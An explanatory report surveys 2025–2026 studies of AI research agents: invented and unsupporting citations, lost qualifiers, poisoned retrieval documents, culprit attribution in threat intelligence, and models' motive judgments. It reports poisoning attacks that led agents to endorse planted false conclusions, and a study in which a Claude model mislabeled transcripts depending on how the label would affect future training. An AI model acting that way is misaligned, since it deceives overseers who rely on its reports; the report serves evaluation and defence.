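In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch examined the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answers to research questions. They used a program to open each link and look up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy of it. Depending on the system, 5–18% of links were dead, and 3–13% of all links were apparently invented.

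The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models that ran a simpler search. Google's Gemini agent accounts for the whole gap, with a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so longer research doesn't necessarily produce more invented links. Most of the systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

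Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that nobody archived counts as invented. This matters for investigators because a disinformation site can disappear within days and leave no archived copy. An agent should save each page when it reads it, so that an editor can later tell a deleted page from an invented one.

Invented links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The tool could not classify 10–20% of the three larger models' links, often because of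 paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. It also tests only whether a page loads, so a model could pass the test by replacing an invented link with a working link to a page irrelevant to the claim.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

A working link to a page on the right subject is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports and used an AI judge to compare each cited statement with its source. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the statements. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 48% of its statements were supported. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 77%.

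These scores may be somewhat harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model could lose points for sentences the citation was not meant to support. The judge also failed any statement whose support was uncertain.

Onweller and colleagues found that two models wrote less accurate reports when allowed more tool calls, such as searches and page visits. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed just as relevant. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. An agent investigating forty websites could easily need 150 calls, so it may be safer for it to write up its answer to each small question before moving to the next.

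The largest check so far concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and collected 7,583 overviews. They used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4% (the figures are rounded). One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

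Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, but the 11% rate could still be too high. Xu and colleagues did not download the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited. If those posts and videos supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them.

Estimates of how often sources support health claims depend heavily on the method. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims. In October 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the cited statements (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation.

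Both results could be right. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that an overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues appear to have required it from the pages attached to the particular statement. Xu and colleagues also used popular searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used realistic patент questions that averaged 44 words. The health study's checking software was stricter than its human reviewers, but the 57% already includes a correction for this. An editor who sees a claim that "95% of statements are supported" should ask which pages counted as possible support. For an accusation, only the pages attached to the accusing sentence should count, because a reader will open those to check it.

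Reports also go wrong when agents lack evidence and fill the gaps from memory. Yu and colleagues, who described this problem, counted the errors in 100 reports from each of two systems. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, included unsupported content in 25 reports, while Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, did so in 80. The GPT-5 system drifted from the user's instructions more often, in 51 reports compared with 7. In an investigation, drift could be as dangerous as unsupported content, since the agent might stop following an instruction not to name a suspect without payment records.

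In 23 reports, Step Deep Research also overlooked conflicts between sources or relied too heavily on one source, and 18 of these reports also contained unsupported content. The two systems differ in both design and model, so the comparison cannot show which caused the errors. GPT-5 also judged the reports, which may have biased the results towards those it had written.

### Lost qualifiers

Sometimes a cited page supports only part of a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in people's. Newer models tended to do worse, although the newest ones tested came from early 2025. In an investigation, the same error could turn "three of the forty domains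 list company A's address" into "the domains list company A's address".

Some tests count a claim as supported even when the cited pages support only a broader or less specific version of it. Xu and colleagues did this with 4.4% of the claims they checked. In one example, an overview gave a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars, but the only cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Counting these claims as failures would raise the overall failure rate from 11.0% to 15.4%. A test of accusations should count them as failures, because the report may have dropped the word "suspected" from what its source said.

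*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a small study, but the closest of these to investigative work. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States, then asked questions a reporter might ask. They found at least one unsupported statement in 12 of 40 responses. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they presented opinions as facts, which Hagar and colleagues call "attribution drift". A senator's opinion from a hearing, for instance, became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Vague hedges such as "is seen as" did not help, because readers still couldn't tell whose view it was.

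The tools also made unsupported claims about speakers' intentions and documents' purposes. For example, ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, an explanation not found in the cited document. This is some evidence that models are less reliable about motives than about names and dates. But one person labelled all the responses, the tools are from mid-2025, and the study covered only one topic.

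An agent that drops the words "prosecutors allege" from an accusation turns a verified finding about the charges into a claim about company A. Hagar and colleagues did not report how often words like "alleged" disappeared, but developers could easily measure this by giving an agent documents with known qualifiers and checking which qualifiers remain in its report.

### How a caveat disappears between agents

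Many research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers extract passages from web pages, researchers turn the passages into notes, and an orchestrator combines the notes into a report. A caveat can disappear at any of these steps, as in this invented example:

| Stage | Text | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Article | "The registry lists an address that company A used until 2021. A company with a similar name has since moved in." | Nothing |
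| Extract | "The registry lists an address that company A used until 2021." | The other company |
| Researcher's note | "Domains registered at company A's address." | The date |
| Final report | "Company A registered the domains." | The difference between using an address and registering a domain |

Each change is small, and an agent that sees only the previous line cannot recover what an earlier agent left out. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that an agent that can barely choose between two answers may pass on the same text as an agent that is certain. The next agent then treats a guess as an established fact. Attaching a signal of uncertainty to the text made the next agent less overconfident in every model they tested.

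Shi and colleagues would prefer agents to pass on part of the model's internal state, because a confidence score does not show why an answer is doubtful. But an editor could not read that internal state, so a sentence explaining the doubt would suit an investigation better. Such explanations also helped human readers in Duke's experiments.

An investigator's answer should contain its own qualifier, such as "possibly company A", so that the doubt stays attached to the claim. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a paper on training agents to report their confidence, includes a prompt that asks for a very short answer with "no extra qualifiers". The agent puts the supporting sentence, its doubts and its confidence into separate fields. This works as long as the next agent receives and uses every field, but if a developer later copies only the answers into a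 table of suspects, the table will omit the doubts.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues examined where errors begin in three open-source systems in August 2026. They sampled sentences from each agent's output on 20 tasks. A model then checked whether each sentence followed from the material the agent had received and whether it carried the right citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of extracts from single documents had errors, compared with 70.8% of sentences in the researcher agents' notes. Most of the faulty sentences in the notes contained something that the agent's material did not fully support. Agents in the other two systems also did best when they summarised one document at a time.

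Yet when Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's final reports, they attributed 84.7% to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the researchers. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported content, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. The tracing method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If a researcher wrote a misleading note and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method blames only the orchestrator. The automated verdicts also matched those of human reviewers only 76% of the time.

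An agent can also repeat an error that another agent made. In one chain that Hirsch and colleagues followed, a search agent invented a claim and the other agents repeated it accurately. Checking each agent's output against the text it received will therefore identify the agent that made the error, but a reader of the final report needs it checked against the original pages.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple remedies on AI-Q. They either gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes, or told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of statements with adequate citations from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so part of the gain could be chance. Using extracts still seems sensible for accusations if each extract includes the surrounding sentences, because the extract in the example above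 had already lost the most important caveat.

### Sources that are false

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents repeat falsehoods from their sources, using 5,933 misleading documents. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. They presented these as academic papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts from institutions of varying prestige. They then added the documents to the material that agents could retrieve, without publishing them online.

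Researchers tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it mentioned or rejected it. No reports failed when there were no misleading documents, but an average of 54.7% failed when there was one. Adding more made little difference, and the rate was 58.3% with five. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one misleading document and 54% after three.

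The systems adopted false conclusions more often when the source looked authoritative. The open-source systems adopted 61% of the false conclusions from documents that looked like academic papers, compared with 37.5% from social media posts. Gemini adopted 54% when the supposed source was a prestigious institution and 8% when it was an obscure one. Some caution about obscure sources is reasonable, but a deceptive site can make itself look prestigious, as the International Burke Institute did.

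Timing had the largest effect. The open-source systems adopted the false conclusion in 40–44% of reports when the misleading documents arrived before or during the research, and in 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that receives a leaked file about a company shortly before a deadline should check it, even if that delays publication.

These figures show that agents can fail to reject documents that a model could have recognised as misleading. Zhu and colleagues had five models with search access examine every document separately, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. The agents evidently did not check their sources in the same way while they researched and wrote. The figures do not measure how often agents repeat falsehoods in ordinary use, because the researchers made sure that false documents were available.

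Extra checking helped DeerFlow, but not enough. Without any defence, it adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. An instruction to confirm important claims with primary or independent sources reduced this to 37–57%. A second agent that checked the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. With both defences the range was 15–62%, and one model did worse with both than with either alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checking agent may have found the same misleading documents again and relied on them. A checker of accusations should therefore look for a different kind of evidence, such as the original payment record, rather than more pages that agree with the accusation.

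### Links from each claim to its evidence

A list of sources at the end of a report makes checking slow, because the reader has to work out which page supports which sentence. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues proposed in February 2026 that every claim should have its own trail of evidence. The trail would start at a source, with its address, the relevant passage and the date, and go through each step of reasoning to the claim. Each connection would have a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and "supports" connections would also have a strength between 0 and 1.

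Four proposed measures describe how well a report can be checked. For example, if a report on the forty websites makes ten claims and eight have a complete trail back to a source, its *provenance coverage* is 80%. If the report has 20 citations and 15 of the cited sources support the claims they are cited for, its *provenance soundness* is 75%. If the sources disagree on four points and the report mentions one of those disagreements, its *contradiction transparency* is 25%. *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

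Rasheed and colleagues want these checks to run while the agent is writing, so that the system can keep unverified claims out of the report. Some developers object that building the trails would be slow and expensive. Rasheed and colleagues reply that checking a report by hand afterwards can cost more than producing it. Their reply is plausible for accusations, where a mistake can do serious harm, but the paper is a proposal and does not test a complete system.

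A report can have a perfect trail to its sources and still be wrong, because the sources may be wrong. A report that faithfully cited one of Zhu and colleagues' misleading documents could score 100% on both coverage and soundness. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the cited pages supported an overview's statements and how accurate the overview was when graded against doctors' criteria. Contradiction transparency counts only disagreements among the sources that the agent retrieved, so an agent that never looks for evidence in company A's favour could also get a perfect score.

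The trail also cannot show that an inference is sound. A hosting record may fully support the statement that the websites share a provider with company A. The agent can link that statement to "company A ran the websites" and label the step as reasoning, but the step may still be invalid. The strength score measures how well a passage supports a sentence. It does not measure how much the shared provider favours company A over a rival, which was only a factor of three in the earlier calculation.

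The trail would still help, because an editor could see where the agent moved from a hosting record to an accusation. It would help more if the agent had to record, at that step, how well the same evidence fits another operator.

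## Tests of AI models that name a responsible actor

Naming a culprit often requires an inference that no source states, so it needs its own tests. Most such tests come from cybersecurity, where companies have published thousands of reports on hacking groups and researchers can easily assemble an answer key. Many of these tests give the model a report that already names the group. Fewer studies hide the name, which is much closer to asking who ran the forty websites.

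### Finding a name in a report

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, March 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports averaging about 3,000 words. Earlier tests with impressive results had used single sentences or paragraphs. The models named the right hacking group 87–89% of the time. When they also had to give the campaign's starting date, they were right 72–77% of the time. Showing them worked examples lowered the score for groups to 82–84%, and further training on sample reports lowered it to 68–80%.

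Mezzi and colleagues call the models inconsistent, but their evidence is weak on naming actors. They asked each question ten times and calculated a range for the average score. When the prompt included worked examples, the range for naming groups had no measurable width. However, the average could stay the same while individual answers changed, if one report went from right to wrong and another did the opposite.

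Mezzi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy. A model assigns a probability to each word fragment it writes, and they measured confidence in an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its fragments. They then calculated the Brier score and the expected calibration error. For the second measure, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. For example, if 60 answers have 90% confidence and 80% of them are right, while 40 answers have 60% confidence and 55% of them are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

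When naming groups, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.15. Both are slightly worse than the 0.13 a model would score if it were right 87% of the time and assigned 100% probability to every answer. Neither measure shows whether the probabilities were too high or too low, so these figures alone don't establish the study's conclusion that the models are overconfident.

### What "background contamination" means

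In October 2026, Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested three newer models on the same collection of reports, GPT-6.1 Sol and the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. On the test reports, the cheaper models found 96–98% of the actors in the answer key, but only 28–34% of the actor names they extracted were in the key. The 28–34% figure looks much worse than the results of Mezzi and colleagues mainly because Qian counted every name a model extracted, while the key lists only the main actors.

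Two AI models labelled a sample of 360 extracted items, and a third settled their disagreements. From these labels, Qian estimated that 1.2% of false positives had no support in the report, 65.6% were "background mentions", and 19.9% concerned the incident but were missing from the key. The percentages add up to 100% only if they include the 10.0% of items that were correct. Excluding those, about 1.3% of false positives would be unsupported and about 73% would be background mentions.

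Qian uses "background contamination" to mean that a model extracts something that appears in the report but does not belong to the incident. For example, a report on one hacking group might mention that another group used the same method years earlier, and a model makes this error if it lists both groups as actors. The 65.6% covers software vulnerabilities and attack techniques as well as actors, and Qian gives no separate figure for actors. Vulnerabilities may account for much of it, since GLM listed about 15 per report when the answer key never had more than two.

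Qian scored only whether the names matched, not whether the models tied a campaign to the right group. A list of extracted names is also not an explicit accusation, but an editor who sees two names in a column headed "threat actor" will probably take both for suspects. Checking that each name appears in the source would catch almost none of these errors, so the check has to establish what the named group did according to the source.

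The instructions cause part of the problem. When Qian asked for only the main actor, the F1 score for actors rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for DeepSeek and from 0.64 to 0.80 for GLM. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1.) GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.68 with the original instructions, about the same as DeepSeek, so a stronger model did not solve the problem by itself. Qian did not test GPT-6.1 Sol with the narrower instructions.

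Some apparent errors arise because security companies often use different names for the same group. A strict comparison would mark "Winnti Group" wrong when the answer key lists "APT41". In one check, accepting such aliases raised the share of DeepSeek's actor names counted as correct from 39% to 57%.

Qian also added one sentence to each of 45 reports, blaming the incident on a different organisation. DeepSeek accepted the new culprit in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%, with high confidence. A model that sees only the altered report has some reason to accept the new claim, but should at least point out any conflict with the rest of the text. The result suggests that a model's confidence in a name mostly reflects the document's text, so an editor can use that confidence to choose which names to check first but not to judge whether a name is right.

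### From triage to a written profile

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on the daily work of security analysts at Microsoft. An analyst decides which incoming articles deserve attention, searches for more material, and then drafts a report covering technical traces, the attackers' techniques, a profile of the actor and how the attack happened. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini they had trained further on security data.

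| Stage | Task | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Accept useful articles | Accepted 91–100% of the useful articles, but only 27–40% of accepted articles were useful |
| Triage | Match the analyst's priority score | 55–60% |
| Search | Find pages with additional information | 0.2–3.5 pages per incident |
| Drafting | Extract technical traces, such as addresses and file hashes | 69–88% of extracted traces correct |
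| Drafting | Identify the attackers' techniques | 18–35% of answers correct; 14–23% of the techniques found |
| Drafting | Describe the actor | Accuracy of 1.5–3.7 out of 5 |
| Drafting | Explain how the attack happened | Accuracy of 3.5–4.6 out of 5 |

Performance fell most where the models had to interpret behaviour instead of copying a string of characters. They also made copying errors, such as when one model reported the identifier of a software revision as the hash of a malicious file. Chen and colleagues conclude that models explain how an attack happened better than they explain who was behind it. All four models scored higher on the first task than on the second, which is consistent with claims about actors needing more inference.

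There are reasons not to make too much of the gap. The models were old by the time the study appeared. An AI judge gave the scores, although it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time after two rounds of adjustment. For the actor profiles, the paper lists scores for o3-mini and the further-trained GPT-4o that differ by no more than 0.001 on any of six criteria, which looks like an error. The test also asked for a description of an actor that the model had already identified, so a low score could mean a thin profile and not a wrong name. (One of the criteria is "attribution", but it measures whether the text credits its sources.)

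The criteria may reward overclaiming. In one example, a model described WIRTE as a hacking group "linked to Hamas", while the experts' text said it was "believed to be linked" to Hamas. Chen and colleagues criticise the model's sentence for being too short but do not mention the missing qualifier. An agent trained on these scores might write longer profiles but be no more careful about saying who is responsible.

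### Inferring the group from its traces

*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system that has to identify the responsible group itself. Rani and Shukla collected 2,229 published threat reports, set aside 30 that appeared after the models' training data ended, and stored the rest in a searchable library. GPT-4o reduced each of the 30 reports to a list of techniques, malicious software, tools, addresses and dates. For each list, AURA retrieved similar passages from the library, and one agent judged whether they were relevant. A final model named the most likely group and a runner-up, and wrote a justification. Rani and Shukla switched off web search so the system could not look up the original report.

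With GPT-4o as the final model, AURA ranked the right group first out of more than 150 known groups in 63% of cases, and the right country first in 87%. The test had only 30 cases, so the true rate for groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 78%.

These figures are pass@3 scores, which means that the system tries each case three times and succeeds if any attempt is right. This suits programming, because a programmer can run three versions of a program and keep the one that works. An investigator has no such test for three possible culprits. If AURA blamed a different company in each attempt and one of them was responsible, the case would count as a success, with no penalty for the two false accusations. An editor would still have to choose which company to name.

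AURA succeeded in 19 of the 30 cases, but one correct attempt out of three was enough for success, so the score does not measure how often a single attempt was right. That rate could be anywhere from 21% (19 of 90 attempts), if only one attempt was right in each successful case, to 63%, if all three were. It would be about 28% if every case was equally hard and the attempts were independent. Counting the runner-up as well allows up to six guesses per case. This helps to explain how Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% on countries, since a few countries account for most of the well-known groups.

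Even a reliable success rate for single attempts would be an average over many cases, so it would not show whether the evidence in one case was strong enough to justify naming anyone. AURA gives no confidence level. It gives reasons, but they can sound just as good when the answer is wrong. In a case that the security company Trend Micro had attributed to APT28, AURA ranked APT29 first, citing that group's reputation for targeting governments and using stolen accounts. Rani and Shukla count this case in AURA's favour because APT28 ranked second and both groups are Russian. But analysts link APT28 to military intelligence and APT29 to the foreign intelligence service, so publishing AURA's first choice would have accused the wrong agency.

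Rani and Shukla had GPT-4o rate AURA's justifications, which averaged 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.7 for coherence. GPT-4o did not rate whether the evidence supported the actor AURA named. An editor should therefore give no weight to how convincing such a justification sounds.

### Why recognising a technique does not identify its user

DISARM is a public catalogue of techniques used in influence campaigns, such as flooding a channel with posts. In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Toledano and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 look for these techniques in posts on X about the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui and in comments made on Moldovan Telegram channels before and during the 2025 election.

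In each round, an agent chose a technique, predicted what traces it would leave, and searched the data for them. It then broke its findings into up to three claims, for example that accounts created in a certain month belonged to the campaign. The system compared each claim with labels that the platform or human investigators had already given the accounts. A claim passed if the accounts it described had at least three times the odds of belonging to the campaign and the result was statistically significant.

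Only 24 of the 84 claims (29%) passed. Half of the 28 technique checks passed, but a check needed only one successful claim to pass, so this figure is generous in much the same way as pass@3. In the X collection, 80% of all accounts belonged to the campaign, so the most striking finding, that 97% of those created in August 2018 did, is less impressive than it sounds. On Telegram, the agents flagged more than 30 suspicious accounts that the human investigators had missed. The search took about 35 minutes of computing time and cost $11.40, so it could be a cheap source of leads.

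In these tests, the agents only had to separate campaign accounts from ordinary ones, not identify who ran the campaigns. The platform had already attributed the accounts on X to Chinese state-backed actors, and researchers at the company OpenMinds had linked the Telegram accounts to Russian operations. Tseng and colleagues point out that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between bot farms operating at the same time, or even between groups working against each other.

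A technique helps to identify an actor only if other suspects are less likely to use it, so flooding a channel does not distinguish between operators who all do it. Other actors can also imitate a distinctive combination of techniques. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) found that 55–80% of the techniques used by AI agents posing as five hacking groups appeared in those groups' documented profiles. They did not test whether the imitations fooled analysts.

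### False flags

There is very little evidence on whether models can recognise planted traces. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on this as one of some thirty tasks. The models had to decide whether somebody had left each piece of evidence, such as text in a program that resembled another group's tools, to mislead investigators. GPT-5 had the highest F1 score, 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.50, and one small model built for cybersecurity scored 0.29.

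GPT-5's F1 score of 0.68 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the traces were planted. If half were, a model that always answered "planted" would score 0.67, almost the same as GPT-5. If only a fifth were, that model would score 0.33, and GPT-5's result would look much better. F1 also combines two errors with different consequences. Accepting a planted trace may lead a model to accuse an innocent party, and dismissing a genuine one may let the culprit escape. An editor would need to know how often each error happens.

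As with Olympic Destroyer, detecting a planted trace would not reveal who planted it. None of the tests here requires a model to detect a false flag and then decide which suspects remain and how probable each one is.

### Tests in which there is always a culprit

In nearly all of these tests, the correct answer to every case is a named actor. Meng and colleagues had models choose the responsible group from a list of candidates, and GPT-5 was right 89% of the time. That is a good result for this task, but in a real investigation the list of suspects may not include the culprit. AURA also chooses among known groups, so it can only attribute a new group's work to an existing one.

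Scoring by accuracy also encourages guessing. Suppose a model faces 100 cases in which its best guess has a 15% chance of being right. Naming someone every time would earn about 15 points and produce about 85 false accusations, while always answering "not established" would earn no points. Meng and colleagues told their models to answer that they needed more context when the evidence was insufficient, but they reported ordinary accuracy for naming actors and did not separately score correct decisions to decline. A better test would include cases that nobody could solve from the evidence provided.

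The answer keys are judgments. In AURA's test, the right answer is whichever group the security company named in its report, so a model gets no credit for naming the correct group when the company was wrong. The scores therefore measure agreement with published attributions, which are usually but not always right.

Models may also remember those attributions from their training data. The collection that Mezzi and colleagues used covers campaigns from 2008 to 2020, which people had all discussed online long before the models' training ended. In a separate task, they gave the models a group's name and description, but no report, and asked for its country of origin. The models were right 70–78% of the time, so they evidently knew many of the published answers. Qian found seven reports in the collection that never name the responsible group. Five of them refer only to "Operation Armageddon",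 the work of a group known as Gamaredon, so a model that answers "Gamaredon" must have learned the connection elsewhere.

None of these studies measured how many right answers came from memory. Rani and Shukla tried hardest to prevent this by testing only on recent reports, but a recent report can contain old clues. In one of their cases, the attackers had used Crimson RAT, a program analysts already associated with the group APT36, and AURA gave this as a reason for naming APT36. Human analysts also use such associations, which can be good evidence if other groups don't have the program. But the method requires the group to have a published history. Company A has probably never appeared in a threat report, so a model's success with famous hacking groups is little evidence that it could identify who ran the forty websites.

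## Tests of how AI models judge motive and intent

Even if an agent established that company A ran the forty websites, it would still have to judge why, and one act usually fits several motives. The closest tests of this come from psychology and AI safety research rather than from investigations. In some, models rate the motives of characters in short stories. In others, researchers place agents in invented companies where somebody seems to be committing fraud and record what the agents do about it.

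### A physician who reports a colleague

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, September 2026) compared five models with 867 people who had answered the same questions for an earlier study. The questions were about a story in which Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or informs the hospital's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. People and models rated twelve statements about Dr Bauer's motives, such as "Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate others", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The statements covered duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm, with three statements for each.

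The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. On average, they rated Dr Bauer's concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did, and duty 0.70 points higher. They rated self-interest 0.91 points lower and intent to harm 1.07 points lower. But most models broadly agreed with people about which of Dr Bauer's choices showed the best character, so a developer who compared only the moral verdicts would have missed the difference in how they rated motives.

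Reporting the fraud also affected the models' ratings differently from people's. In the smaller of the two human samples, people rated a physician who reported the fraud no higher on concern for others than one who kept quiet, and 0.66 points higher on intent to harm. All five models rated the reporting physician higher on concern for others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and none rated that physician more than 0.49 points higher on intent to harm.

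Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave the story to Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all five models rated concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and intent to harm lower. The Claude models' ratings of duty were close to people's, except when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper. In that case, their ratings were 0.47 to 1.21 points higher.

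This could affect an investigation that relies on a whistleblower, such as a former employee who leaks company A's invoices. Under Directive 203, an analyst should describe any motives that affect the source's quality. An agent that assumes the employee acted from duty may not check whether the company had just fired them. A hostile motive would be a reason to look harder for signs of forgery, though it would not make the invoices false.

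### Reading the model's internal state

A model might rate malice low because it detects little malice, or because training has taught it not to report the malice it detects. Wu and Shi used linear probes to try to separate these explanations in Gemma. A model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for texts with a certain property and low for others.

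Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive, using 70 everyday events. They wrote each event in four versions that differed only in the sentence stating the motive. In one event, Tom tells the landlord that a neighbour keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, he does this out of respect for rules, out of worry about the dog, to get the neighbour's larger flat, or to get the neighbour into trouble after an argument.

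The researchers then applied the probes at the moment when Gemma was about to rate Dr Bauer. They converted both the probe's score and Gemma's own rating to the same scale:

(score for Dr Bauer − average for the opposite motive) ÷ (average for the motive − average for the opposite motive)

A result of 1 means that Dr Bauer's case scores like texts that state the motive outright, and 0 means it scores like texts that state the opposite motive. The opposing pairs were duty and intent to harm, and concern for others and self-interest. The table gives the results for a physician who told the compliance office or the authorities.

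| Motive | Probe, compliance office | Rating, compliance office | Probe, authorities | Rating, authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings for duty and concern were much higher than the probe readings. Its ratings for self-interest and intent to harm did not differ significantly from the readings. Wu and Shi conclude that the model attributes extra virtue when it answers, but that its low ratings for malice reflect a weak internal signal rather than suppression.

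The evidence for added virtue is fairly strong, at least in this model, because it held under three ways of setting the zero point. The evidence against suppression is weaker. The probe's readings of intent to harm were slightly higher than Gemma's ratings in both cases, and the study could have missed a small real difference. When the story stated outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the probe's reading was at least 0.90 in every version, but Gemma's rating was as low as 0.52 in one of them. Gemma's ratings may therefore understate malice when the text makes it explicit. A linear probe can miss information that a weighted sum does not capture. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same check on the Claude models.

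Wu and Shi also altered Gemma's internal state directly, by adding part of the difference between its average states for malicious and dutiful texts. When they added 88% of that difference, Gemma's ratings of intent to harm matched people's, and its ratings of self-interest nearly did. But Gemma already rated concern for others 0.53 points higher than people did, and the change widened that gap to 0.78 points. No single adjustment reproduced the human pattern, so a developer who makes a model more suspicious in this way should check what else has changed.

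A model's stated verdict can also depend on the verdict's expected consequences. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had Claude models label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview that this label would discourage such refusals in future models, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they reversed the stated consequence, the rate fell to 16.7%. They chose transcripts that Claude models were likely to care about, so these rates are probably unusually high.

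Giving the model an option to decline reduced the wrong labels to 4.4%, but the model then never gave the correct label, even though the transcripts clearly supported it. An option to decline can therefore prevent clearly supported findings as well as false ones. It would be sensible not to tell an agent what will happen to company A if the agent finds that the company acted on purpose.

### What a grudge changes

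Rating scales prompt a model to consider malice, so Wu and Shi also tested which motives Gemma names on its own. They used a different story, in which Stephan, an insurance employee, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In the earlier human study, 201 people explained the employee's behaviour in their own words. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of the story's four endings.

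Depending on the ending, people named a hostile motive in 8.5–16.3% of their answers, and Gemma did so in 0–1%. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, Gemma's figure rose to 55–93%. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair produced only 0–7%. (The researchers kept just the first sentence of each completion, which may have left Gemma less room to mention a second motive.)

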